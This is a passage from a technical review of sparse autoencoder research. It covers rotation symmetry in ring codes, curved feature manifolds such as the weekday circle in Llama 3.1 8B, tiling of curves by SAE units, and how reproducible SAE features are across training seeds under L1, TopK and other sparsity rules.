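The ring's angle does not affect performance. Turning the ring by 10 degrees gives each input the code that an input 10 degrees away had before. Since all the inputs are equally common, the same codes occur equally often, and a decoder that turns with the ring can use them just as well. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth accept this and add that it remains true under standard models of neural noise, but they object to interpreting differences between RSMs as differences in function. The same caution applies to interpreting single units, since the stretch of the ring to which a unit responds may reflect only the starting weights and training noise.

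A task that breaks the symmetry can fix φ, as the four-unit ring shows. Suppose a linear read-out of the four units must produce ReLU(x₁), the rightward part of the input, as well as reconstruct the input. At φ = 0, the first unit's activation equals ReLU(x₁). At φ = 45 degrees, no weighted sum of the activations equals it, because ReLU(x₁) has a kink at ψ = 90 degrees, where all four activations are smooth. The task error therefore depends on φ, although the L1 penalty still does not.

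Dorrell is more optimistic about RSMs. The efficient coding problems mentioned earlier are convex in the RSM, and the paper argues that this makes the choice of RSM "far from arbitrary". But a convex problem can have many equally good solutions. One of Dorrell's main examples minimises the average squared activation plus a squared penalty on the decoder, for non-negative codes that reconstruct exactly. As with factors spread evenly over a square, every angle of the four-unit ring is equally good on an even circle. For any exact code of an input x of length one,

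1 = Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·x) ≤ ‖z‖√S

where S is the sum of the squares of the positive dot products dᵢ·x. Averaged over the circle, S is a quarter of T, the total squared length of the atoms, so the average squared activation cannot be less than 4/T. The four-unit ring reaches this limit at every angle.

Convexity implies that the average of two optimal RSMs is also optimal. Averaging the RSMs at 0 and 45 degrees gives a similarity of 0.25 between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which matches the lowest value for eight units in the table above. The solutions therefore include larger rings as well as every angle of the smallest ring. Dorrell's result also assumes more neurons than data points, because limiting the number of neurons makes the problem non-convex.

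### One factor per unit

The claim that penalizing energy makes each unit encode a single factor assumes that the data have definite factors. On a ring, the factors could be the coordinates cos ψ and sin ψ. At φ = 0, each unit encodes the positive or negative part of one coordinate, and at φ = 45 degrees, every unit responds to both. The two codes have the same reconstruction error, L1 penalty and squared energy. But the choice of axes is arbitrary, and rotating them by 45 degrees would make the second code the one that separates the factors.

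For linear codes, Dorrell and colleagues derived an inequality whose left side must be strictly larger than its right for the factors to separate. On the ring, a neuron that mixes the coordinates with weights w₁ and w₂ has a minimum of −√(w₁² + w₂²) before its bias, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so both sides equal w₁² + w₂².

Alternatively, the angle could count as one factor. Dorrell and colleagues extend their range result to variables such as an angle on a circle, so an efficient code may use one group of units for the angle and another for an unrelated variable. An energy penalty could then explain why a group of units represents only the angle, but not where on the ring each unit responds. This distinction may matter for SAEs too, since *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that SAE units tile curved sets of activations.

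L1 can still favour separate factors when the data have a weaker symmetry. The two sparse sources considered earlier have the same distribution after a quarter-turn, yet L1 favours the true axes when the sources are rare enough. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth leave open how much symmetry is needed to remove that preference.

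## Curved features in language models

Language models represent some concepts along curves instead of single directions. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order. Interpretability papers often call these curves, and similar surfaces, manifolds. Each unit in a sparse autoencoder represents a single direction, so the autoencoder needs several units to reconstruct a curve, and the sparsity penalty affects how many it uses.

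### Evidence from steering

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether these curves affect a model's output. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and recorded its activations at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along that curve and tracked the probability the model assigned to each day.

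Steering along the curve shifted probability steadily from each day to the next. Steering along a straight line between two days, which cuts across the middle of the ring, made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Months, letters and ages gave similar results. Even without steering, distances along the curves correlated with distances between the model's output distributions, at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlations were 0.89 for weekdays and 0.36 for ages.

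In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found more shapes at layer 19 of the same model. Years lay on a helix, temperatures along a line, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it. Steering again changed the output smoothly. For temperature, they shifted the activation for a sentence about the weather in small steps and tracked words ranging from "freezing" to "burning".

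### Seven days or a continuous circle

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the weekday ring is seven separate states. They steered Llama 3.1 8B around the ring at layer 2, which left most of the network to process the altered activation. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 changed the output smoothly, but activations that late translate almost directly into output probabilities, so this is weak evidence that the concept is continuous.

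Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs whose activations fall between the days on the ring. Adding a time of day moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. In prompts that asked for an hour, steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step off the ring changed it by up to 1.8 hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days pulled the activation towards the centre of the ring, not into the gap between those days. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words shifted all seven days together, and subtracting that shift left seven clusters of activations.

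Weekdays have only seven values, so they are a likely place to find separate states. Gupta and colleagues did not test colours or temperatures, for which a continuous curve is more plausible. They also found that the output scores of the weekday names explain a good part, but not all, of the step pattern.

If the data contain only seven points, an SAE can describe them completely with seven units, one atom per day, and the data determine each atom's direction. Data that fill the circle evenly leave the overall rotation of the atoms undetermined, as in the ring model.

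### Why finer tiling lowers the penalty

Suppose inputs lie evenly around a circle of radius one, and N atoms of length one are spaced evenly around it with gaps of δ = 2π/N. For an input at angle t past one atom, the exact code with the lowest L1 uses that atom and the next one. Their activations are sin(δ − t)/sin δ and sin t/sin δ, which add up to

cos(t − δ/2) / cos(δ/2)

The sum is 1 when the input coincides with an atom and highest halfway between two atoms. Its average over the circle is

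(N/π) tan(π/N)

| Atoms | Mean L1 of the exact code | Mean squared error with one active unit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

Reconstructing a point on the unit circle from four perpendicular atoms takes a total activation of 4/π on average, and spacing more atoms around the circle brings that average towards 1. It cannot fall below 1, because atoms of length one can only add up to a vector of length one if their activations total at least 1.

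The last column shows that limits on the number of active units can also favor tiling. Four atoms reconstruct the circle exactly with two active units per input. With 24 atoms, one active unit reconstructs it nearly as well, so the other can represent something else in the input.

If the loss is the squared error plus 0.1 times the L1 penalty, the loss of the best codes falls modestly, from 0.122 with four atoms to 0.098 with unlimited atoms.

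Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on this circle and show results for 4, 8 and 24 units. As the number of units rose, each became active on a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of units on the circle, and at least 10,000 on higher-dimensional spheres.

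### Why another ring kept only four units

In Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's 15-unit networks, by contrast, the L1 penalty left only four units active, though the two set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth | Michaud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder biases | None described for these runs | Trained |
| Control on weights | Weight decay of 0.1 | L1 weighted by atom length |
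| Length of inputs | Varies | Fixed at one |
| Effect of L1 | Four units stay active | Many units share the circle |

A ReLU unit without a bias always covers half of the circle, so it needs a negative bias and longer encoder weights to cover a smaller arc. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that a unit with a peak response of 1 that covers an angle ω needs weights of length 1/(1 − cos(ω/2)). A unit that covers half the circle therefore needs weights of length 1 and no bias, while one that covers 45 degrees needs weights of length 13.1 and a bias of −12.1.

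Weight decay penalizes the squared length of a unit's encoder weights, which is 173 for the narrow unit and 1 for the wide one. Strong weight decay would therefore discourage fine tiling even if the units had biases. The L1 penalty used by Michaud and colleagues does not penalize long encoder weights. Biases and unrestricted encoder weights together probably explain most of the difference between the two studies, but neither study changed one condition at a time, and the length of the inputs also matters.

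### When the length of the input varies

When Michaud and colleagues repeated their experiments with inputs whose lengths ranged from 0.5 to 2, the tiling stopped. For data in d dimensions, the loss levelled off at about 2d units, or four for a circle. This suggests a pair of opposed units for each dimension, as in the quarter-turn ring. The loss levelled off in the same way for JumpReLU autoencoders.

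The narrow unit from the previous example shows why. With weights of length 13.1 and a bias of −12.1, it outputs 1 for an input of length 1 in its preferred direction. Doubling the input's length raises the output to 14.1 instead of 2, and halving it drops the output to 0. The output of a unit without a bias scales in proportion to the input's length, but such a unit responds to too wide a range of directions for fine tiling.

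The obstacle to finer tiling is therefore the encoder, not the penalty, since finer tiling would still lower the L1 of the best code at any fixed length. A TopK encoder may avoid the problem because it compares units with one another instead of with a fixed threshold. If its biases are zero, doubling an input's length leaves the same units active and doubles their activations. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders on these shapes, so their result does not show how a TopK encoder would behave.

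Activations in language models do vary in this way. Gupta and colleagues found that even uncertainty between two days put the activation 21 to 27% closer to the centre than certainty about one.

### Units spent on common curves

Units that refine a common curve are not available for rarer features. To estimate how serious this is, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model of how neural networks divide their capacity. They assume that each unit serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The average loss is then

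Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of units it receives, and Lᵢ is the loss on that feature. The nᵢ add up to the total number of units, N.

For a feature that is either present at a fixed strength or absent, one unit does the whole job and further units add nothing. If all features are like this, an SAE with N units learns the N most common ones. For curved features, the model assumes that the loss falls gradually, as n^(−β). It also assumes that the i-th most common feature has a probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)). At the best allocation, an extra unit is worth the same wherever it goes, which gives

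nᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is smaller than α, the exponent is less than −1 and the sum over all features converges. The most common curves then take up a fixed share of the units however large the SAE is, and the number of features with at least one unit grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, increasing the number of units tenfold increases the number of these features only fivefold. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one unit grows in proportion to N.

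A single curved feature can be enough to cause the problem. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, and its β was far below α. An SAE with 100 million units found only 3 million features because most of the units were used to represent the curved one.

It is not known whether real SAEs meet this condition. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, but their estimates of α are much less certain. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, they measured how quickly the activity of units falls with rank. They found exponents between −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpreted as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. By their own definition, though, the exponent is −(1 + α), so α would be negative and β could not be smaller than it. They also estimated an α between 0.07 and 0.34 from the rate at which language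 models improve with size, by assuming that an SAE's features are the same things that larger models learn.

Tightly packed atoms would be a more direct sign of tiling. In Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, relatively few atoms had a near-identical neighbour, and when Michaud and colleagues inspected such atoms in one SAE, the neighbours all belonged to dead units. Near-identical pairs were more common in an L1-trained SAE for the image network Inception-v1, but those pairs could be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues consider the result on varying lengths the strongest reason to doubt that curves take up most units in practice.

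### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways for an SAE to represent a curve. In capture, the SAE uses the same small group of atoms for every point on the curve, and these atoms span the subspace that contains it. The alternative is tiling, which takes two forms. In shattering, each unit covers its own stretch of the curve, and units are seldom active together. In dilution, many overlapping units are active at once, and no small group accounts for the curve.

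A dictionary provably captures a curve if k of its atoms span the curve's k-dimensional subspace, its coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is small. The proof uses an idealised decoder based on orthogonal matching pursuit, which allows negative activations. Ordinary SAE activations cannot be negative, so an SAE can need more than k atoms. For example, a circle spans two dimensions, but two atoms with non-negative activations reach less than half of the directions in the plane. At least three are necessary, so a test that requires two atoms to represent a full circle is too strict.

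To see when each pattern appears, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 shapes in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each input was the sum of points on four randomly chosen shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms and k from 3 to 25. For each shape, they selected the few atoms that best matched its subspace, set all other activations to zero, and measured how much of the shape's variance the selected atoms reconstructed.

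At the lowest k, unrelated shapes shared units and each shape was broken up. Compact groups appeared at intermediate k, and at high k many redundant units were active at each point. A sparser code was not always better. The best value of k is less clear. Bhalla and colleagues report that capture peaked near k = 4, but four shapes together span about ten dimensions on average, so capturing all of them should take at least that many active units. Their grouping method, described below, worked best with k between about 8 and 16, which is closer to that estimate.

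Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on Llama 3.1 8B, most with 32,768 or 65,536 units. None produced compact capture. As they allowed more units per curve, reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions that the curve spans. Individual units responded to limited stretches of a curve, and these stretches overlapped at their edges. On the curve for calendar years, some units were active every ten years, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. They classify this mixture as dilution. Because units cannot be negative, a closed curve around the origin needs at least one more unit than it otherwise would. This may explain a small part of the excess, but not why reconstruction levels off only far beyond that minimum.

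The years example also shows that a unit can be easy to describe and still represent only part of the concept. A unit for years ending in 7 does not distinguish 1907 from 1997, so recovering the year requires reading several units together.

### Grouping units by joint activity

If a curve is spread over many units, a researcher has to find out which units belong together. Comparing atoms is unreliable, because units on opposite sides of a ring have atoms that point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues use patterns of activity instead. They record each unit as active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1) on each input and fit an Ising model, a model from physics for interacting on/off variables:

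p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of units. The value hᵢ accounts for how often unit i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if units i and j tend to be active together, given the activity of all the other units, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture should produce mostly positive couplings, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. An algorithm then groups units with strong couplings of either sign.

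On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes well enough to recover their geometry. The theory behind the couplings assumes that every pattern of active and inactive units is possible, but TopK rules out most patterns by fixing the number of active units. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues used a BatchTopK autoencoder. They took the three units that best represented each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and compared five measures of similarity. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one unit is active given that another is, separated the concepts most cleanly, while the similarity of the atoms did not.

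The test covered only nine units. When applied to the whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as an unexpected group for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because diluted units take part in several patterns at once, which makes the groups less distinct.

### Do curves explain unstable dictionaries?

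Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves can explain why separate training runs learn different dictionaries. Many tilings represent the same curve equally well, so different starting weights could lead to different sets of units. An evenly filled ring supports this reasoning, because its tiling can be rotated by any angle without representing the ring any worse.

Their most relevant test compared SAEs of different designs using optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. The atoms and the units' activations on random text both matched poorly. When they restricted the comparison to inputs from one curve, the SAEs agreed closely. They conclude that SAEs share the geometry of a curve even when their units differ.

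That result is compatible with the explanation but does not establish it. They describe no comparison between different seeds of the same design, and differences between TopK and L1 autoencoders may come from the designs themselves. Some agreement on the curve is also expected, because any SAE that reconstructs the inputs well must preserve their arrangement in some form. The claim about unstable dictionaries is therefore an inference from the existence of equivalent tilings.

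Codes can also be unstable without curves. TopK autoencoders learned very different codes from one run to the next on Nelson and colleagues' artificial data, which contained only straight feature directions. A direct test of whether curves contribute to instability would be to train the same SAE with several seeds and check whether the units that change are mostly those on curves. If curves do contribute, units for temperature or colour should vary more between seeds than units for the seven weekdays, because the weekdays form clusters that give the atoms fixed directions to align with.

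## Do two training runs find the same features?

Several groups have trained the same SAE repeatedly with different seeds, usually keeping the data and its order fixed so that only the starting weights differ. How much the runs agree depends on the sparsity rule, the length of training and the method used to compare the dictionaries.

### Matching two dictionaries

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two atoms are, is their dot product after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for atoms that point the same way and 0 for atoms at right angles. Because each run can learn its atoms in a different order, a comparison also needs a rule for pairing them. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each atom in the first dictionary with the most similar atom in the second, so several atoms may share a match. One-to-one matching gives each atom its own match and picks the pairing with the highest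 total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently.

Suppose the first run learns the atoms a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0, 1), and the second learns b₁ = (1, 0, 0), b₂ = (0, 1, 0) and b₃ = (0, 0, 1). The cosine similarities between the two sets are as follows.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

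With a threshold of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching finds a counterpart for all three atoms of the first run, because a₁ and a₂ can both match b₁. One-to-one matching pairs b₁ with a₁ because this gives a total similarity of 2.6, compared with 1.8 if b₁ goes to a₂. That leaves a₂ with b₂ at 0.6, so only two atoms pass. Nearest-neighbour matching also finds only two counterparts if it starts from the second run, because the best match for b₂ is a₂, at 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, the two rules agree.

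Most papers use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions rarely meet this threshold, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are nearly always close to right angles. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one of two trained dictionaries at random before matching them, and no pair reached 0.7.

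Units with matching atoms can still respond to different inputs, just as Nelson and colleagues' theorem allows one dictionary to have two different codes. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this with L1-trained SAEs on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted one unit's contribution from a layer's activations, separately did the same for its match from another seed, and compared how each subtraction changed the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of units, and none passed after Li shuffled the matches.

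Applied to the two contributions themselves, the same error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the atoms, ρ is the cosine similarity of the units' activations across inputs, and r is the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. The most favourable r still leaves an error of 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two atoms with a similarity of 0.7 would fail at the layer itself even if their units were active on exactly the same inputs. The usual threshold can identify related features, but it is too low to establish that they are interchangeable.

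### How many units recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter matching rule than most. They matched the encoder weights and the atoms separately, and counted a unit as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 units, trained on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M over 8 billion tokens, shared 42% of their units. SAEs with about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

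Training more SAEs produced matches for only some of the features that two runs did not share. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the units in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as SAEs were added, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted it better than one that fell to zero.

Many of the unmatched units were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The unit it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Units that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a single run evidently misses some features that a person would recognise.

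Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added units or raised k, and rose when they trained for longer. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that overlap also rose with the amount of training data. It compared BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, matching units by Paulo and Belrose's rule. With 5 million tokens, 2% of units matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 25 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct well long before its units become reproducible.

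The same paper proves that SAEs converge to the same features as the training data grows if, among other conditions, training reaches the lowest possible loss and every solution with that loss has the same features. Runs with different seeds can therefore learn different features either because training stops in different local minima or because several dictionaries share the lowest loss. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to local minima, but their experiments do not rule out the second explanation.

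### Stable and unstable units in GPT-2

It takes more than two runs to distinguish a unit that recurs in half of all runs from one that recurs in nearly all of them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the activations of GPT-2's layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 units and k = 64, and was trained on a billion tokens. For every unit in one SAE, they measured the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a unit with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a unit stable if that fraction is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. About 52% of units were stable and 10% were unstable. They matched units by nearest neighbour, but one-to-one matching selected almost the same units, with an overlap of 0.978.

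Unstable units were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling. According to automatic descriptions, typical unstable units responded to words containing "cran" or surnames starting with "Hart", while stable units responded to phrases such as "no longer" or to words about teenagers. GPT-5 sorted units into the two groups with 88% accuracy from these descriptions alone.

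Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable units contribute by setting random groups of units to zero. They removed four unstable units for every stable one, to make up for the unstable units being active less often and less strongly. Removing even large numbers of unstable units barely reduced the variance the SAE explained, and only slightly worsened GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Removing far fewer stable units did much more damage.

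As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of units fell and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens, so units in the middle range were still becoming more reproducible.

A control experiment repeated the autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable units disappeared and unstable ones dominated, yet automatic descriptions of the units could still score highly. So a convincing description is weak evidence that a unit reflects something the model has learned. Whether units recurred across training runs distinguished the trained model from the untrained one much more clearly.

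Among SAEs with 16,384 units, the size of the unstable group ranged from 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B to 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2. Adding units increased this percentage in some layers and decreased it in others, so Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries overlap less between training runs does not hold everywhere.

### L1 compared with TopK

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared sparsity rules on the same GPT-2 layer, with the same number of units.

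| Method | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |

At an L0 of about 60, the L1 penalty almost eliminated unstable units, but the L1 SAE explained less of the variance than the TopK SAE (0.833 compared with 0.892). Poorer reconstruction is probably not the only reason for the greater stability, because the L1 SAE with an L0 of 91 explained about as much variance as the TopK SAE with k = 32 and still had far fewer unstable units. However, it used nearly three times as many active units.

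Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap between GPT-2 SAEs trained with L1, both plain ReLU and gated, than between TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. A likely reason is that TopK's loss doesn't penalize the size of the activations. In the earlier example with two sparse sources and four units, a TopK rule with k = 2 reconstructs every input perfectly at every angle, so its loss is no lower at the true axes than elsewhere. An L1 penalty is lower at the true axes when the sources are rare. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly suggest that additional penalties reduce the number of nearly equivalent solutions.

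A smaller k also makes TopK more stable. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 units on Pythia-70M and counted a unit as stable if it recurred in both of two other runs. The stable share was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Most units at k = 256 were rarely or never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about L1. They matched features one-to-one between dictionaries and averaged the similarity of the pairs, counting opposite directions as equal. On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, a TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true dictionary and an L1-trained SAE scored 0.63. On language-model activations, TopK runs scored 0.80 against one another.

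*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) leaves this conflict unresolved but reports a suggestion from Paulo and Belrose that differing numbers of dead units may explain part of it. Without an auxiliary loss, a dead unit keeps roughly its random starting direction, so a dictionary with many dead units scores badly however well its live units agree. Almost no units were unstable in Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 runs, so few could have been dead. The evidence suggests that L1 is the more reproducible choice on language models when its units stay alive, although its reconstruction is worse.

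### Features that share a plane

An atom from one run might be unstable, meaning that it fails to recur in another run, because the other run missed that part of the activations or because the other run represented the same part with different atoms. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces that each run's unstable atoms span. The main directions from one run's unstable atoms described another run's unstable atoms almost as well as that other run's own main directions did. The runs therefore seem to cover the same region with different atoms.

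They then built artificial data in which this was certainly possible, with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one two-dimensional plane. Each input was the sum of eight random features, each with a strength of 1. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 separate features almost perfectly. Units for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs and matched the true directions poorly, although the runs found roughly the same plane.

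This is the same rotation ambiguity as in the four-unit network, but inside a larger dictionary. However many of the 20 features are present, their contributions add up to one point in the plane. About half of the inputs contain at least two of these features. A few atoms spread around the plane can reconstruct any such point using two neighbouring atoms at a time, and rotating all the atoms together changes the reconstruction and the number of active units very little. TopK limits that number, but rotated atoms can meet the limit about as easily as the true ones.

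The data still contain some information about the true directions, which an evenly filled circle would not. About a third of the inputs contain exactly one feature from the plane, and subtracting the other seven features reveals its direction. To recover these directions, Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which one unstable unit was active, added the reconstruction error back to that unit's contribution, and sorted the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centres matched the true directions much better than the trained atoms had. But the method relied on knowing that there were 20 features. Retraining the encoder around the new atoms did not improve the variance explained, so using the correct directions would have done little to reduce the training loss. The test used only TopK, so it is unclear whether an L1 penalty would have found the correct directions.

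The evidence that GPT-2's unstable units arise in this way is weaker. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable atoms occupied roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable atoms. The unstable atoms were therefore more concentrated, but far less so than 20 features in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues present the mechanism as a possible source of instability and do not claim that it produces every unstable unit.

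Lim and colleagues expected atoms with many close neighbours to recur least, because they would have the most freedom to rotate. On Pythia-70M, these crowded atoms recurred most, which counts against freedom to rotate as the main explanation for instability. When a stable unit was compared with an unstable one, the stable unit was the more crowded 82% of the time. Matched stable units were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, so the matches were not accidental pairings with a neighbour. The 20 features in the artificial plane are crowded and unstable, so most crowding in Pythia-70M must have another origin. Fine tiling of curves would also place atoms close together, so it is a less likely source of most of the instability in that model. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may hold concepts that every run has to represent.

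### Weight penalties and pooled features

One proposed fix is a penalty on the squared weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried this on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. They kept the atoms at length one, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder weights. The share of live units that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%.

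Most of this increase comes from having fewer units. At k = 40, the penalty cut the number of live units from 16,384 to 1,699, so while the shared fraction rose from 2% to 35%, the number of shared units rose only from about 328 to about 595. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 units would learn similar features, but they did not train one. The surviving units were more useful for steering. Adding a unit's atom to the model's activations shifted the text towards the expected concept in 13% of trials, compared with 6% without the penalty. These figures cover only units for which an automatic method could produce a valid description.

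Brzozowski and Chung report that aligned training also improves agreement between seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the atoms of several independently trained SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 atoms that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable units, so TopK's better reconstruction does not require its unstable units. On *SAEBench*, the combined SAE did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on two others. The method needs several full training runs to produce one dictionary. The brief training also made some atoms less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions can still help reconstruction.

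### Archetypal dictionaries

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts each atom to a weighted average of reference points taken from the data, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The reference points are the centres of 32,000 clusters found by k-means. A relaxed version lets each atom move a limited distance from its average. On DINOv2, the average similarity between matched atoms from different runs was 0.93 for the relaxed version, 0.71 for an L1-trained SAE and 0.54 for TopK. The relaxed version explained 89.3% of the variance, almost exactly as much as TopK.

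Brzozowski and Chung object that these runs all started with identical atoms, each placed exactly at one of the same cluster centres. Agreement after training could therefore mean only that the atoms had not moved far. To test this, they gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting atoms. The table gives the distance between two runs, which is one minus the average similarity of matched atoms.

| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia 160M: distance | Pythia 160M: variance explained |
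|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With the shared start, ordinary TopK runs agreed more closely than archetypal ones and reconstructed better. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia from random starting weights. Under nearest-neighbour matching, the distance between these runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK runs reached 0.17, so the archetypal restriction slowed convergence rather than causing it.

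They raise a second problem with the measurement. If the activations have a large mean, every cluster centre contains that mean, so all the centres point in similar directions. On Pythia, the average similarity between different centres was 0.36 and dropped to almost zero once they subtracted the mean. Without this correction, unrelated atoms can look alike. The experiments cover only one class of images and one layer of one language model, but they show that a shared start is enough to produce the reported kind of stability.

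### Reproducible but wrong

Agreement between seeds means that the objective and training procedure lead to the same answer, which can be wrong. An L1 penalty that shrinks an activation from 1.0 to 0.7 does so with every seed. In the two-source example with each source active 80% of the time, the mixed axes have a lower penalty than the true ones, and three-quarters of random starts lead to the mixed axes. Two runs are therefore nine times as likely to agree on the mixed axes as on the true ones.

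Song and colleagues argue that consistency is a good proxy for correctness. In their artificial test, agreement between runs and similarity to the true dictionary rose together and ended at about the same level. But the TopK SAEs in that test had as many units as there were true features, and k equalled the true number of active features. With those settings, as in Nelson and colleagues' synthetic test, runs that agree and reconstruct well have probably found the true dictionary, but researchers can't match the settings this way for a language model because they don't know either number.

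A feature can also be real even if training runs don't agree on it. The 20 features in Gerasimov and colleagues' plane generated the data just as much as the other 80 did, but keeping only reproducible units would have discarded most of the units that represented those 20.

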